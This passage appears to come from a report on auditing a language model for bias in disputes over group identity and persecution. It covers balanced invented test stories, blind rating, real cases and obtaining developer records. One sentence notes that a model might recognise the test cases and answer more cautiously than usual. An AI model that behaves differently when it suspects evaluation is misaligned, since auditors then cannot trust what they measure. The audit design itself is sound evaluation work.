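The rule therefore has a distinctive pattern, in which persecution matters only when the reasons are balanced. With 200 stories, the margin of error on each difference is at most about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a strong preference. If the flood raises inclusion as much as persecution does, the model is probably responding to suffering in general. If the model always includes or always excludes, the auditor can't balance the stories but will know that the model isn't following the rule.

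The auditor should also swap the groups' names and the order in which the stories introduce them, in case the model prefers whichever comes first. Answers that consist of a single label can be scored without a judge. For longer answers, human raters should check a sample without seeing the story's ending, because a judge that sympathised with the persecuted might read the answers differently if it knew the ending. Anthropic has published an open-source test of political even-handedness with thousands of prompts across hundreds of political stances, and its code could be a useful starting point.

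After the invented cases, the auditor could test real ones. Disputes in which the excluding group is more persecuted would be the most informative, because self-identification and the rule then give different answers. The Messianic dispute is a candidate, at least when the comparison covers everything each party has suffered. But a model may have memorised an answer to a famous dispute, so a pattern in the invented cases might not appear in the real ones. A model might also recognise the invented cases as a test and answer more cautiously than usual.

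Even a clear result would show only that the model behaves as if it followed the rule. The annotators or worst-group training could produce the same pattern without anyone having chosen it. To find out whether anyone did, an auditor would need the developer's instructions and training records. US agencies are well placed to ask for them, because Vought allows them to request the results of bias tests and the system-level instructions for questions that are "subject to individual interpretation".
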